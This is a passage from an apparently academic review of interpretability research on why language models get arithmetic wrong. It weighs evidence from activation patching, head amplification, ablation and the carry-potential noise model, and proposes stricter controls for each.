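The patch also replaces activations in layers where the donor run may already have computed the answer. In the 8B model, a probe on the last token first predicted the answer with more than 50% accuracy at layer 19, in all three formats. The patch covers layers 16 to 31, so most of the patched layers come after layer 19.

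In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) studied three-digit addition in the same model and found a sharp boundary near layer 17. After that layer, the last token almost entirely controls the sum, and later attention layers are largely unnecessary. Whatever determines the answer is therefore already at the position where Naganna and colleagues apply their patch.

The shared neurons' labels are another reason for concern. In the symbolic format, 1,813 of the 2,304 labels (79%) given to the 8B model's shared addition neurons concern properties of the result, such as its range, digits or remainder. Copying the activations of such neurons from a run that computed 158 would tend to copy the information that the result is between 150 and 180 and ends in 8.

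If the copied activations already contain the answer, the patch could succeed even if the failed run had done no useful calculation. The donor and target runs have the same correct answer, so the recovery rate can't be used to tell which run computed it.

The patch sets the neurons' activations directly, so it also bypasses their input weights. If the patch succeeds, the neurons' value vectors can produce the correct answer. This rules out one form of missing mechanism, in which no neuron raises that answer's logit. It does not show that the input weights would respond correctly to the residual stream in the failed run. They can respond correctly to the other format, as they did in the solved run, so at most the model lacks a way to turn the symbols into the right inputs.

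### What a donor with different numbers would show

The method of Naganna and colleagues includes a control for this problem, in which the donor solves a different sum. But their written results compare the matched donors only with random neurons and give no recovery rate for the mismatched ones. Suppose the model answers "226 - 68 =" with 168, and the researcher copies activations from a code version of 341 − 117, whose answer is 224. The output could be any of the following:

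| Output after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 158, the target's correct answer | The donor supplies something general, such as stronger activation of neurons used in subtraction, and the target's own numbers still determine the answer |
| 224, the donor's answer | The patch carries in a finished answer |
| 154 or another mixture | The patch carries some properties of the donor's answer, here its last digit, and the target supplies the others |
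| 168, the original error | The patch is too weak, or the neurons help only when their values agree with the rest of the run |

Only the first outcome would be strong evidence for a weakly activated mechanism. The other three would all count as a recovery rate of zero, so the researchers would need to record which number the model gives as well. An output of 224 would remove the main reason for thinking the mechanism was present but too weak on the failed run, though it wouldn't prove that the mechanism was missing.

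A low recovery rate from mismatched donors can therefore be misleading. In many patching studies it supports the claim, because it shows that the patch needs the right donor. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), for instance, attributes an effect to a circuit only if matched donors do better than donors with the same rule but different tokens, and better than random attention heads. It also notes that any recovery that remains when the tokens change must come from content that does not depend on them. For arithmetic errors, this remaining recovery is the important part, because a donor that helps only when it has the same operands may be helping because it has the same answer.

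*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) reports that much of the effect remained when the patches came from a different problem. On puzzles given to a Qwen model, patches from a clean run of the same problem recovered 60% of 30 cases, and patches from a different problem recovered 43%. Patches from one donor, used for every case, recovered 55% of 31. The differences are uncertain with so few cases, but the patches were clearly not just supplying the answer to each puzzle.

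That audit also used a control that overwrites the same location with zeros. In one test with 100 cases, zeros recovered 52%, compared with 70% for the clean donor, so much of the apparent repair came from removing the original activations. Patching random neurons doesn't control for this, because it changes a different part of the network. The problem is probably smaller for arithmetic, where a disturbed model could output any of up to 1,000 numbers. Still, zeroing the shared neurons on failed sums would show how often the right answer already ranked second.

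Another check would be to copy activations from a solved problem with the same answer but different operands, such as from 201 − 43 to 226 − 68, which both equal 158. If this repaired 226 − 68 as often as copying from a solved version of the same problem did, while copying from problems with other answers failed, the patch would be transferring the result rather than the operands or a general signal to subtract.

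### Setting neurons to a chosen digit

If a small set of late neurons can force a wrong digit as easily as a right one, a successful repair is weak evidence about why the sum failed. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how far such neurons control Llama 3 8B's output on addition. They used exact patching to select 320 neurons in layers 16 to 31. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at about 92%.

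They then trained linear classifiers to read the result's units, tens and hundreds digits from the 320 activations, and each classifier was more than 90% accurate. A set of late neurons like the one Naganna and colleagues copy can therefore contain most of the information needed to write the answer.

To change a digit, say from 6 to 7, they ranked the neurons by their weight in the classifier. They set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. With this method, 120 + 16 gives 137. Across all pairs of digits, the results were:

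| Digit changed in Llama 3 8B addition | Top neurons used per digit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 50 | 81.4% |
| Tens | 50 | 68.1% |
| Hundreds | 100 | 39.0% |

Success depended on the digits. Changing a final 8 to 7 worked 99.9% of the time, but changing a final 9 to 4 worked only 21.9% of the time. When the hundreds digit was originally 0 or 1, the method almost always failed. Changing the units digit was also harder in the 3B and 70B models, with success rates of 49.4% and 42.3%. These tests change one digit at a time, so they do not show that researchers can make a model output any number they choose.

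The same method corrected 213 of 388 wrong units digits, or 55%. The researchers didn't need a solved run of the same sum, but they had to know the correct digit to choose which neurons to set. The intervention therefore supplied part of the answer, as a matched donor may.

If the failed sums already contained a weak version of the correct digit, that digit should be easier to force than an arbitrary wrong one. Instead, the success rate was lower for correcting a digit (55%) than for changing one (81.4%). This comparison is only rough, because failed sums may be harder to influence in general. A fairer test would compare how often the method produces the correct digit with how often it produces another wrong one, using the same failed sums.

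This test would also help with cross-format patching. The researcher would copy activations into the failed sum from a donor with a different answer and count how often the donor's answer appears. If it appeared in around 97% of additions, the matched recovery rate would show how much control these neurons have over the output, but would show little about what was wrong with them. The patched neurons may not always have that control, however, as patching fails to repair the sign errors discussed later.

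### Failures in all formats and faults in earlier layers

The transfer experiment requires a solved version of each problem, so it excludes problems that the model fails in all three formats. These are the failures most likely to come from a missing mechanism. In code, the 8B model solves all but 78 (3%) of the multiplication problems, so at most 78 fail in all three formats. If the patch corrected 80% of the failed symbolic products that the model solves in code, it would correct at least 70% of all 621 failed symbolic products.

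The limitation is more serious for the 1B model, which fails 674 products in code. Up to 27% of all its products could have no solved version in any format from which to copy activations. A high recovery rate in that model would apply only to problems it had already solved at least once.

Late neurons can also activate weakly because earlier layers failed to move an operand to the last token. If 68 reaches the last token in the code version but not in the symbolic one, copying the late neurons' activations from the code run repairs the symbolic run without revealing that the fault was in the earlier layers.

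Naganna and colleagues cite a finding by Mamidanna and colleagues that the sparse attention connections that bring operands to the last token in direct arithmetic fail on word problems and code. The formats may therefore share the late neurons but reach them by different routes. Naganna and colleagues tested only MLP neurons and left the routes to future work.

Researchers could test for this by copying the attention outputs before layer 16 that bring the operands to the last token, without copying the late neurons' activations. To check that the late neurons still do the calculation, they could copy just one operand from a different sum. If the target is 30 + 12 and the donor is 40 + 25, copying the first operand should produce 52 (40 + 12), which is the answer to neither sum.

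*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) uses this kind of patch on a task where the model applies a table to a language to get a symbol. The donor and target prompts have different tables, so if the patch transfers only the donor's language, the model should apply the target's table to it and give a symbol that is not in the donor's prompt. This worked best in layers 36 to 42. In deeper layers, the patch copied the donor's own symbol, so whether a patch tests a computation or copies an answer can depend on the layer.

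### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A patch can also change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their concern is with patches that copy only one direction in a component's activations, which may combine several neurons. They illustrate it with a tiny network that has three hidden units and returns its input:

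h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The network uses only h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, as it is always 0. Now suppose a researcher copies the direction h₁ + h₂ from a donor run with input 5 into a target run with input 1. This sum is 5 in the donor and 1 in the target, so the patch has to raise it by 4, and it does so by adding 2 to each unit:

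| | Target run | Donor run | Target after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ (disconnected) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| h₂ (dormant) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ (normally used) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The patch produces exactly the donor's output, although it does not change the unit that the network uses. The difference in h₁ determines the size of the change, and h₂ passes that change to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which the model has to name the recipient of an object. Patching one direction in the layer 8 MLP removed 46.7% of the correct name's logit lead over the wrong one. When they excluded the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the lead. In contrast, a direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect when they excluded its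 disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that in the tiny network, even an ordinary patch of the single unit h₃, which everyone agrees is the right unit, fails the test and so counts as an illusion. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights map to zero, and these weights use h₂ and h₃ only in the combination 2h₂ + h₃. What remains of the h₃ direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

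Wu and colleagues see such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this second point. They argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logits by almost half is still important. They also found directions with strong effects after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is hard to explain if those directions belong to a learned mechanism.

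The objection applies less strongly to sets of neurons. Makelov and colleagues optimised a direction to change the output, whereas Naganna and colleagues chose neurons from a fixed list, using solved prompts rather than the failures they later tried to repair. Their knockout test also shows that the model normally uses the shared neurons in all three formats, so the set as a whole is not dormant on solved sums.

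Patching only selected neurons can separate neurons that usually cancel each other out. Suppose that in the solved code run, neuron A adds 3 to the correct answer's logit and neuron B subtracts 3, while both are inactive in the failed symbolic run. A patch that includes A but not B raises that logit by 3, even though the two neurons had no net effect in the code run. The model could then give the right answer because of a net increase that occurred in neither original run.

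The division results may show this. When Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of larger sets of neurons from code to symbols, the recovery rate fell. They suggest that the larger sets include neurons with code-specific activations, which interfere when the model reads out the answer in symbols. But the recovery rate would also fall if the smaller sets had left out neurons that normally cancel part of the patch's effect.

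Patching all the MLP neurons in layers 16 to 31 at the last token would help to show whether cancellation explains the recoveries, because neurons in those layers that cancel each other out would be patched together. If this larger patch repaired as many sums as the smaller one, cancellation within those layers would be an unlikely explanation. But the larger patch would copy even more of the donor's finished answer, so the researchers would have to run it with mismatched donors too.

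## Correct components overridden by faulty ones

Patching in activations from a correct run may also bring in the answer, but scaling a component up or switching it off uses only what the failed run already contains. Rai and colleagues scaled components up to support their explanation that faulty components interfere with correct ones, first on the task of closing parentheses and then on arithmetic.

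### Sound heads in the parentheses task

Seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, had to complete lines of code such as `print(str(str(160`, which needs three closing parentheses. The tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has to choose between four tokens. All seven were almost perfect on lines that need one or two closing parentheses, but GPT-2 XL scored 0% on lines that need three or four.

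Rai and colleagues calculated each attention head's logit contributions, as they did for each neuron, and counted the head as correct on a line if it favoured the right token over the other three. A head that always favours four parentheses would be correct on every line that needs four, so high accuracy on one kind of line is weak evidence of a sound mechanism. They therefore called a mechanism sound only if its head or neuron reached 70% accuracy on at least two of the four kinds of line.

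Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, only 27 reached 70% accuracy on one kind of line, six on two kinds, and one on all four. That last head, in layer 30, was almost always correct, while the whole model averaged 96%. But the head had an easier task, since it only had to rank four tokens, whereas the model presumably had to rank the right token above the rest of its vocabulary.

RASteer ranks components by how many kinds of line they handle, then by how reliably they promote the right token. It multiplies the output of the top-ranked components by a constant of at most 2.0. Amplifying ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on lines that need three or four parentheses. Accuracy on the other lines stayed near perfect with the same kind of steering, so a constant bias towards one token can't explain the improvement.

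However, the repair doesn't show what caused the errors. In Pythia 6.9B, amplifying four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, and so did amplifying four entirely different heads. The two sets can't both have been the only weak point. RASteer also leaves the faulty components unchanged, so it tests their role only indirectly.

### Amplifying heads in arithmetic

For arithmetic, Rai and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Each prompt had two operands, an operator and an equals sign, and the operands and result were all between 0 and 500. They used 750 problems to rank the heads, 350 to tune the steering and 350 to test it.

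Arithmetic has no equivalent of the four kinds of line, so they ranked heads by recall alone. A head promotes the correct answer r on a given problem if

ℓᵣ ≥ τ · max ℓ

where ℓᵣ is the head's contribution to the logit of r, max ℓ is its largest contribution to any token, and τ is a threshold, which they set to 0.5 for parentheses. Recall is the share of problems on which the head promotes the correct answer. They then amplified the 30 heads with the highest recall. The table also gives, in brackets, the share of the original failures that remains:

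| Accuracy before and after | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% (100%) | 0% → 0% (100%) | 17.5% → 17.5% (100%) | 19.7% → 23.7% (95%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.4% → 31.7% (92%) | 0% → 2.5% (98%) | 14.4% → 34.7% (76%) | 19.9% → 34.8% (81%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3% → 84.3% (89%) | 87.9% → 88.0% (99%) | 74.1% → 80.1% (77%) | 78.2% → 79.9% (92%) |

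The largest gain, about 20 percentage points for Pythia on multiplication, still leaves roughly three quarters as many failures as before. These are net figures, so steering may have fixed additional problems while breaking others. With 350 test problems, gains of one or two points could also be due to chance.

GPT-2 XL solved no addition or subtraction problems, before or after steering. The model may lack a mechanism for arithmetic, or RASteer may have amplified the wrong components. It scaled only attention heads, while other studies found that late MLPs produce the results of sums. Amplification can also break a working mechanism. In the parentheses task, GPT-2 Medium scored about 100% with ten heads amplified. When Rai and colleagues also amplified five heads that mattered at earlier positions in the line, accuracy fell to 4%.

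Where steering did work, the repaired problems could have failed through weak activation or interference, since doubling repaired both in the three-neuron example.

### Whether the heads compute the answer

Recall is a lenient standard for arithmetic, because a head that raises every number's logit equally has perfect recall: the correct answer's logit is as high as any other. Amplifying such a head could still improve accuracy if the model tended to output something other than a number. This tendency is plausible for Pythia, which did much better in another study when the prompt contained instructions.

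A head may also promote a common answer. If Rai and colleagues drew evenly from all pairs of operands with a product of at most 500, about 24% of the products would be 0, since any number can be paired with 0. A model that always answered 0 would then have scored above Pythia's original 14.4%, though below 34.7%. A bias towards 0 that corrected most of these answers without affecting the others could account for the whole gain. Another 24% of the problems would be multiplications by 1, on which a head could promote the correct answer just by copying the other operand.

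Addition is a better test because no single sum is the answer to more than about 0.4% of the possible problems. Pythia's six-point gain on addition is therefore stronger evidence than its much larger gain on multiplication that the heads carry information about the particular sum. However, the addition gain could still be explained by the heads making numbers in general more likely.

Researchers could separate a constant lean from information about the problem by splitting each head's output h into its average over many problems, h̄, and the rest. With a multiplier α, RASteer adds

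(α − 1)h = (α − 1)h̄ + (α − 1)(h − h̄)

to the residual stream. The h̄ term is the same for every problem, so it cannot contain the answer to a particular one. If adding only this term produced the same gain, the heads would merely be leaning towards certain outputs, much as some layers push a minus sign on every determinant problem in a case discussed later. If the gain came from the other term, the heads would be supplying something specific to the problem, though this could still be a copied operand.

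Two simpler controls would be to amplify 30 randomly chosen heads and to leave out problems that involve 0 or 1. Rai and colleagues report neither for arithmetic.

### Switching off a head

Removing a faulty component tests the interference account more directly. If the model then gives the right answer, it must already have contained what it needed to produce that answer, because the removal adds nothing. In the small network that learned modular addition, deleting the memorised material restored the right answers to unseen sums.

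In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty attention heads in models that write out their working. They used tasks that can be made longer without requiring a new skill, such as tracking a coin through 50 events in which named people flip it or leave it alone. In 78.6% of its errors on the coin task, Qwen2.5 7B recalled the wrong name. They compared ten of these errors with ten correct predictions at the same kind of position.

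They set one head at a time to zero at every position and measured how the probabilities changed. Some early-layer heads were necessary for any sensible prediction. Apart from these, the heads that supported the wrong names were almost entirely different from those that supported the correct ones. Switching off any one of four heads raised the correct name's probability by about 0.6 on average.

In the failed runs, the correct name also ranked high in two later heads that write the answer. Its average rank among all tokens was 4.3, compared with 2.5 for the wrong name. After repairing the errors, Li and colleagues searched again for the heads that supported the correct name, and 14 of the top 15 were the same as in the runs that had been correct from the start. The repaired runs therefore seem to have used the model's normal mechanism, which is good evidence that something had overridden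 it before the repair.

Removing the faulty head weakened the wrong name and also increased the information about the correct name in later heads, so the faulty head had probably been suppressing the correct computation in the layers above it. Researchers who measured only those layers might have concluded that the mechanism was weakly activated. Interference in one layer can therefore cause weak activation in another.

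A repair by removal can thus come about in several ways, which the two logits would help to distinguish:

| Change after the removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer's logit falls, correct answer's stays the same | The component directly supported the wrong answer |
| Correct answer's logit rises | The component suppressed the correct computation |
| Both fall, the wrong answer's more | The removal may simply have damaged the network |

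### Faulty heads in long calculations

Two of the tasks involve arithmetic. One is multiplying a three-digit number by a six-digit one (eight-digit for Qwen3 8B), and the other is adding and subtracting 50 numbers below 100 in a chain.

To correct errors as the model writes, Li and colleagues trained a small language model to choose from a list of eight to ten faulty heads. When the main model is uncertain about the next token, their method switches off three heads separately and takes a majority vote. They also tested a version in which they told the method exactly where the errors were:

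| Accuracy | Original | Automatic correction | Correction with known error positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Multiplication, Phi-3 Mini | 8.1% | 11.5% | 15.8% |
| Multiplication, Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Multiplication, Qwen3 8B | 24.7% | 29.3% | 47.1% |
| Chain of 50 numbers, Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Chain of 50 numbers, Phi-3 Mini | 1.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
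| Chain of 50 numbers, Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Chain of 50 numbers, Qwen3 8B | 92.7% | 93.6% | 95.8% |

Even when the error positions are known, 73% of Qwen2.5's failed multiplications and just over 60% of its failed chains remain wrong. The automatic version does worse, partly because it misses errors. It intervenes only when the model's prediction has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) above 0.3, but Qwen2.5's errors in these two tasks averaged about 0.2.

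Most of these errors come from losing track of the calculation, not from adding or multiplying incorrectly. In multiplication, 96% of Qwen2.5's errors came from taking the wrong digit of the second number or shifting a partial product by the wrong number of places. In the chains, 76% came from recalling the wrong operation, for example adding a number instead of subtracting it. The results are therefore evidence of interference in how a model keeps track of a calculation, and weaker evidence about how it answers "226 - 68 =" directly.

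The choice between adding and subtracting is also a weak test because there are only two plausible options, so any disturbance that makes the wrong one less likely tends to restore the right one. Picking the correct digit out of six by accident is harder. On multiplication, choosing heads by training worked better than choosing them at random, which suggests that the particular head matters.

Li and colleagues also tried deleting the model's most likely token and sampling another. This lowered accuracy on multiplication, so rejecting that token alone doesn't explain the gains. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to resampling, because if the detector stops at a correct digit, resampling always replaces it with a wrong one, while switching off a head may leave it unchanged.

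Most of the heads on Qwen2.5's list are in the first layer, so removing one changes the input to almost everything above it. Such a head may supply ordinary information that later layers misuse in some contexts, rather than compute a wrong answer itself.

### Patching reworded problems

Failed attempts to repair a run are harder to interpret than successful ones. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, studied grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a standard test set. They made 677 pairs of an original problem and a version with the same meaning. The new version changed the names in 341 pairs and the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars".

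A pair counted as a flip if the model solved the original but failed the reworded version. This happened in 45.1% of pairs for Mistral 7B, 33.5% for Llama 3 8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers then tried to repair the first 60 flips for each model.

In the patching experiment, they replaced the residual stream at the tokens that differed with its values from the original problem, one layer at a time. In the ablation experiment, they set either the attention or the MLP output of one layer to zero. Ablation recovered a case if removing the component in at least one layer gave the right answer, and patching presumably used the same standard:

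| Recovered cases out of 60 | Patching | Removing an MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43 (71.7%) | 46 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 (5.0%) | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 29 |

Qwen had at least part of the mechanism for these problems, although the patching results alone might suggest that it was missing. Qwen solved every problem in the sample in its original wording, and removing one MLP restored the right answer in 29 of the 60 cases.

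The patch could fail even if the mechanism was intact. It restores only the tokens that differ, but by the middle layers other positions may already have copied information from the changed words, and the patch leaves those copies in place. The failure may also depend on several layers or positions that the researchers would have to restore together. Han and colleagues focused on the answer's position, so the patch may not have undone errors the model had already made in its working.

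Qwen's complete lack of recoveries is also surprising because patching very early layers should nearly restore the original input. Restoring every changed token before the first layer in effect gives the model the original problem, so it should produce its original answer. The patch may therefore have misaligned the two versions of the problem. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" reverses the order of the number and the currency, and a new name may take up more tokens than the old one. Checking that a patch before the first layer restores the original answer would rule out misalignment.

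Llama's 43 recoveries are more informative. If the patch covered only the changed words in the question, it can't have brought in a finished answer, because those positions receive information only from earlier text and most of the problem usually comes later. But the patch brought in information about the particular problem. When Han and colleagues instead steered the models with the average difference between original and reworded problems, they repaired only 27 of Llama's 222 flips (12.2%), 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. A weak general signal would therefore explain few of these failures.

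### How much a successful removal proves

The 29 Qwen recoveries favour interference, but the standard is lenient because a case counts as recovered if removing the MLP from any one of Qwen's 28 layers produces the right answer. If each removal had a 2.3% chance of doing so, about 48% of cases would recover at least once, which is the observed share.

The recoveries were unevenly spread across cases. On average, removing the MLP restored the answer at 2.15 layers per case. If this average covers all 60 cases, about 89% of them would have had at least one recovery had the recoveries been independent. The recoveries must instead have been concentrated in about half the cases, with four or five effective layers in each. This could mean that several MLPs supported the wrong answer together, or that the wrong answer led by so little that many different disturbances could overturn it.

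Han and colleagues acknowledge the limits of setting outputs to zero, which replacing the outputs with their averages would partly avoid. Researchers could also remove the same MLPs on reworded problems that Qwen solves. If this broke as many correct answers as it repaired wrong ones, the 29 recoveries would mostly show that the model's answers change easily. If the correct answers stayed correct, as they largely did when Li and colleagues switched off single heads in the coin and multiplication tasks, the removed MLPs would be much more likely to have caused the errors.

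## Carry errors in adding three long numbers

A model can also get a sum wrong because an intermediate value is slightly off, even when the computation is present, runs at normal strength and has no strong competing computation. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain carry errors this way. They tested Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 36 layers, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

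Qwen3 writes one digit per token, starting from the left, so it needs the carry into each column before it has written any of the digits to the right. It got 86.3% of the digits right on the test sums, but only 28.1% of the complete answers. The researchers stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so all the digits before each error they analysed were correct.

### The carry as a continuous quantity

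The raw sum of a column is the total of its three digits, without the carry from the right. With three numbers, this carry can be 0, 1 or 2.

Wen and colleagues define the carry potential Φ of a column as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the raw sum one column to the right, r₂ the raw sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the raw sums are 5, 14 and 11. The hundreds column has a potential of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so its carry is 1 and its digit is 5 + 1 = 6. The full answer is 651.

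In their noisy quantization model, the network estimates Φ with a random error and then rounds the estimate down. If the error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of Φ, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers carries that come out too low and the second covers carries that come out too high.

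If σ = 0.05 and the potential is 0.97, the correct carry is 0, but the boundary at 1 is 0.03 away, or 0.6 standard deviations. Q(0.6) is about 0.27, so the carry is wrong about 27% of the time. With a potential of 1.5, both boundaries are ten standard deviations away, so an error is practically impossible.

One sum that the model got wrong in the paper is 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401, which equals 1,315,288,899,060. The model wrote the first six digits correctly, then put a 9 in the millions column instead of an 8. The digits in that column add up to 18 (7 + 9 + 2). The columns to the right add up to 899,060, which gives a potential of about 0.90 and a carry of 0, but the model's 9 fits a carry of 1.

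Wen and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the model gives the same answer each time it sees the same sum. The 27% is therefore the predicted share of different sums with this potential that the model gets wrong. The error term, or "noise", stands for everything about those sums that the formula leaves out, and its cause may be systematic.

### How well the formula fits

Wen and colleagues grouped the digits by carry potential and found that off-by-one errors were frequent at carry potentials near 1 and 2 and rare halfway between. The formula fitted these error rates with an R² of 0.80 and a σ of about 0.05. The fit excludes larger errors, but 657 of the 705 errors at the fifth digit (93%) were off by one. The first and last columns followed a different pattern.

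The same shape appeared in Qwen3-8B (σ = 0.05) and Gemma-3-4B (σ = 0.07), with an R² of at least 0.70 in both. The estimate was less precise with more numbers to add. In Qwen3-4B, σ rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. When σ is 0.25, even a potential of exactly 0.5 leads to a wrong carry almost 5% of the time.

The location of the errors is the best evidence against the other explanations. A model with no mechanism for carrying should fail as often at a potential of 1.5 as at 1.02, because both need a carry of 1. A carry signal that was too weak would cause errors on only one side of each boundary. If the signal were 5% too small, 1.02 would shrink to 0.97 and lose its carry, but 0.97 would shrink to 0.92 and still round down correctly. Amplifying the signal by about 5% would then fix the errors.

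When the model's estimates are imprecise, its carries are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and Wen and colleagues show examples of both. Amplification wouldn't help much with these errors. If the true potential is 1.02 and the model estimates 0.97, amplification would restore the missing carry, but it would also produce a false carry when the true potential is 0.97 and the model estimates it correctly. Counting how many carries are too high and how many are too low would therefore be a simple test for weak activation.

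Results from small transformers trained only on addition suggest that training can make the carry more precise. An incompletely trained model had the same pattern of errors near the boundaries, while in a fully trained model the activations for different digits formed more isolated clusters.

### Steering near and far from a boundary

Wen and colleagues also tried to move the carry directly. They took columns whose raw sum ends in 3 and calculated two average activations in the last layer, one for columns where the model correctly wrote 4 (a carry of 1) and one for columns where it correctly wrote 5 (a carry of 2). The difference between these averages gave them a steering direction. They then measured how far they had to push four individual activations along it before the output changed:

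| Carry potential | Correct digit | Model's digit | Push that changed the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | about +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | about −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | about +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | about −0.5 |

The two wrong digits, which lie close to the boundary at 2, took a smaller push to change than the two correct ones. This is more consistent with a slight imprecision than with strong support for a wrong answer.

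This is weaker evidence that the direction represents a carry. After the last layer, the model only scores the tokens, so a direction that leads from a typical 4 to a typical 5 will favour 5 whatever else it represents. Digits whose scores lead by a small margin will change first. A stricter test would find the direction in an earlier layer and apply it to a column with a different raw sum. If the direction represents the carry, it should also turn a 7 into an 8.

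### Does the model retain the right answer?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the model retains the correct information even when it writes a wrong digit. A logistic probe on the last layer's activations at the fifth digit predicted the correct digit with 94.85% accuracy. Other probes predicted the last digit of the raw sum with 98.60% accuracy and the carry with 96.84%.

The 94.85% accuracy was measured on a dataset balanced for this target, presumably with equal numbers of each digit. If the dataset did not also contain equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, most of that accuracy could come from digits the model got right. At the model's usual accuracy, a probe that copied the model's output would score 86% without correcting any errors.

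The researchers also replaced the model's digits with a probe's predictions of the correct digits, which corrected only 31.73% of the errors. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the replacement used a different probe, a small multi-layer network trained on all digit positions. But the 31.73% is more relevant to failed sums, since it covers only digits that the model got wrong.

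They did somewhat better by reading the raw sum and the carry potential separately and adding them outside the model. One version, with a tolerance of 0.1, left the model's digit alone if any potential within 0.1 of the reading could explain it. To find out which reading was worse, they also ran versions in which they supplied either the true carry or the true raw sum:

| Source of the new digit | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits kept | Digits right overall |
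|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | – | – | 86.26% |
| Probe for the correct digit | 31.73% | 97.65% | 89.13% |
| Probes for raw sum and potential | 44.39% | 94.07% | 87.27% |
| The same, with a tolerance of 0.1 | 30.46% | 98.13% | 89.56% |
| Probe for raw sum, true carry | 69.3% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| True raw sum, probe for carry | 65.4% | 94.6% | 90.5% |

Supplying the true carry raises accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true raw sum gives only 90.5%. Wen and colleagues see this gap as proof that the carry is the main bottleneck. The 96.0% figure also means the raw sum must be readable at most positions, because knowing the carry would help much less if the model couldn't add the digits of a column or did so only weakly.

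However, most of the gap comes from digits that were already right. Using the probed carry makes 5.4% of them wrong, compared with only 1.0% for the probed raw sum. Since 86% of all digits were right, this accounts for about 3.8 percentage points of accuracy. The probed raw sum also corrects more of the errors (69.3% against 65.4%), which accounts for about half a point. The raw sum was therefore almost as hard to read as the carry on the digits the model got wrong.

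Some failures may therefore come from adding the column wrongly. Wen and colleagues accept that a minority do, and in their plots these errors are scattered instead of lying near the boundaries. Alternatively, the activation may have drifted so far towards the wrong digit that the probe for the raw sum gives a wrong reading. The table alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the case for an imprecise carry depends more on where the errors occur.

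### What a probe combines and what the model uses

A probe could read both the raw sum and the carry perfectly even if the model had not combined them into an answer. Suppose the last layer contains a raw sum of 8 and a carry of 0 in separate directions. A probe with hidden layers can learn from thousands of examples to add them. The model has no layers left in which to do this, so it outputs 8 only if earlier layers have already combined the two parts in a way that favours that digit.

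Timing matters here, as it did for the late sums that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. In Qwen3-4B, the raw sum, carry and correct digit all become readable at around layer 24. But when Wen and colleagues applied the output vectors to earlier layers, the correct digit did not emerge until about layer 30. A test of whether the model can use a more precise carry would target the layers in between.

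For example, the failed column might have a raw sum of 8 and a potential of 0.97, and the model writes 9. An experimenter could replace its carry signal with one from a column with a raw sum of 3 and a potential of 0.5. If the model then wrote 8, its later layers would have combined the clearer carry signal with the failed column's raw sum. If it wrote 3, the patch would have brought in the other column's digit.

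*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* offers better evidence that the correct digit is readable during failures, because Gemma 2 2B got half of the sums in the dataset wrong. The probes predicted the hundreds digit of the correct answer in three-digit additions with over 90% accuracy. Even if they were correct on every sum the model solved, they must also have been correct on at least 80% of the sums it got wrong.

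The researchers also asked whether the probes did the addition themselves. At layer 5, the probes recovered each digit of the two operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they recovered the correct result only in much later layers. The researchers concluded that the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the result instead of adding the operands.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not every version. The training set had only 560 sums, which may be too few for a probe to learn addition from the operands. Learning to combine a raw sum with a carry is much easier, and the later layers may contain both.

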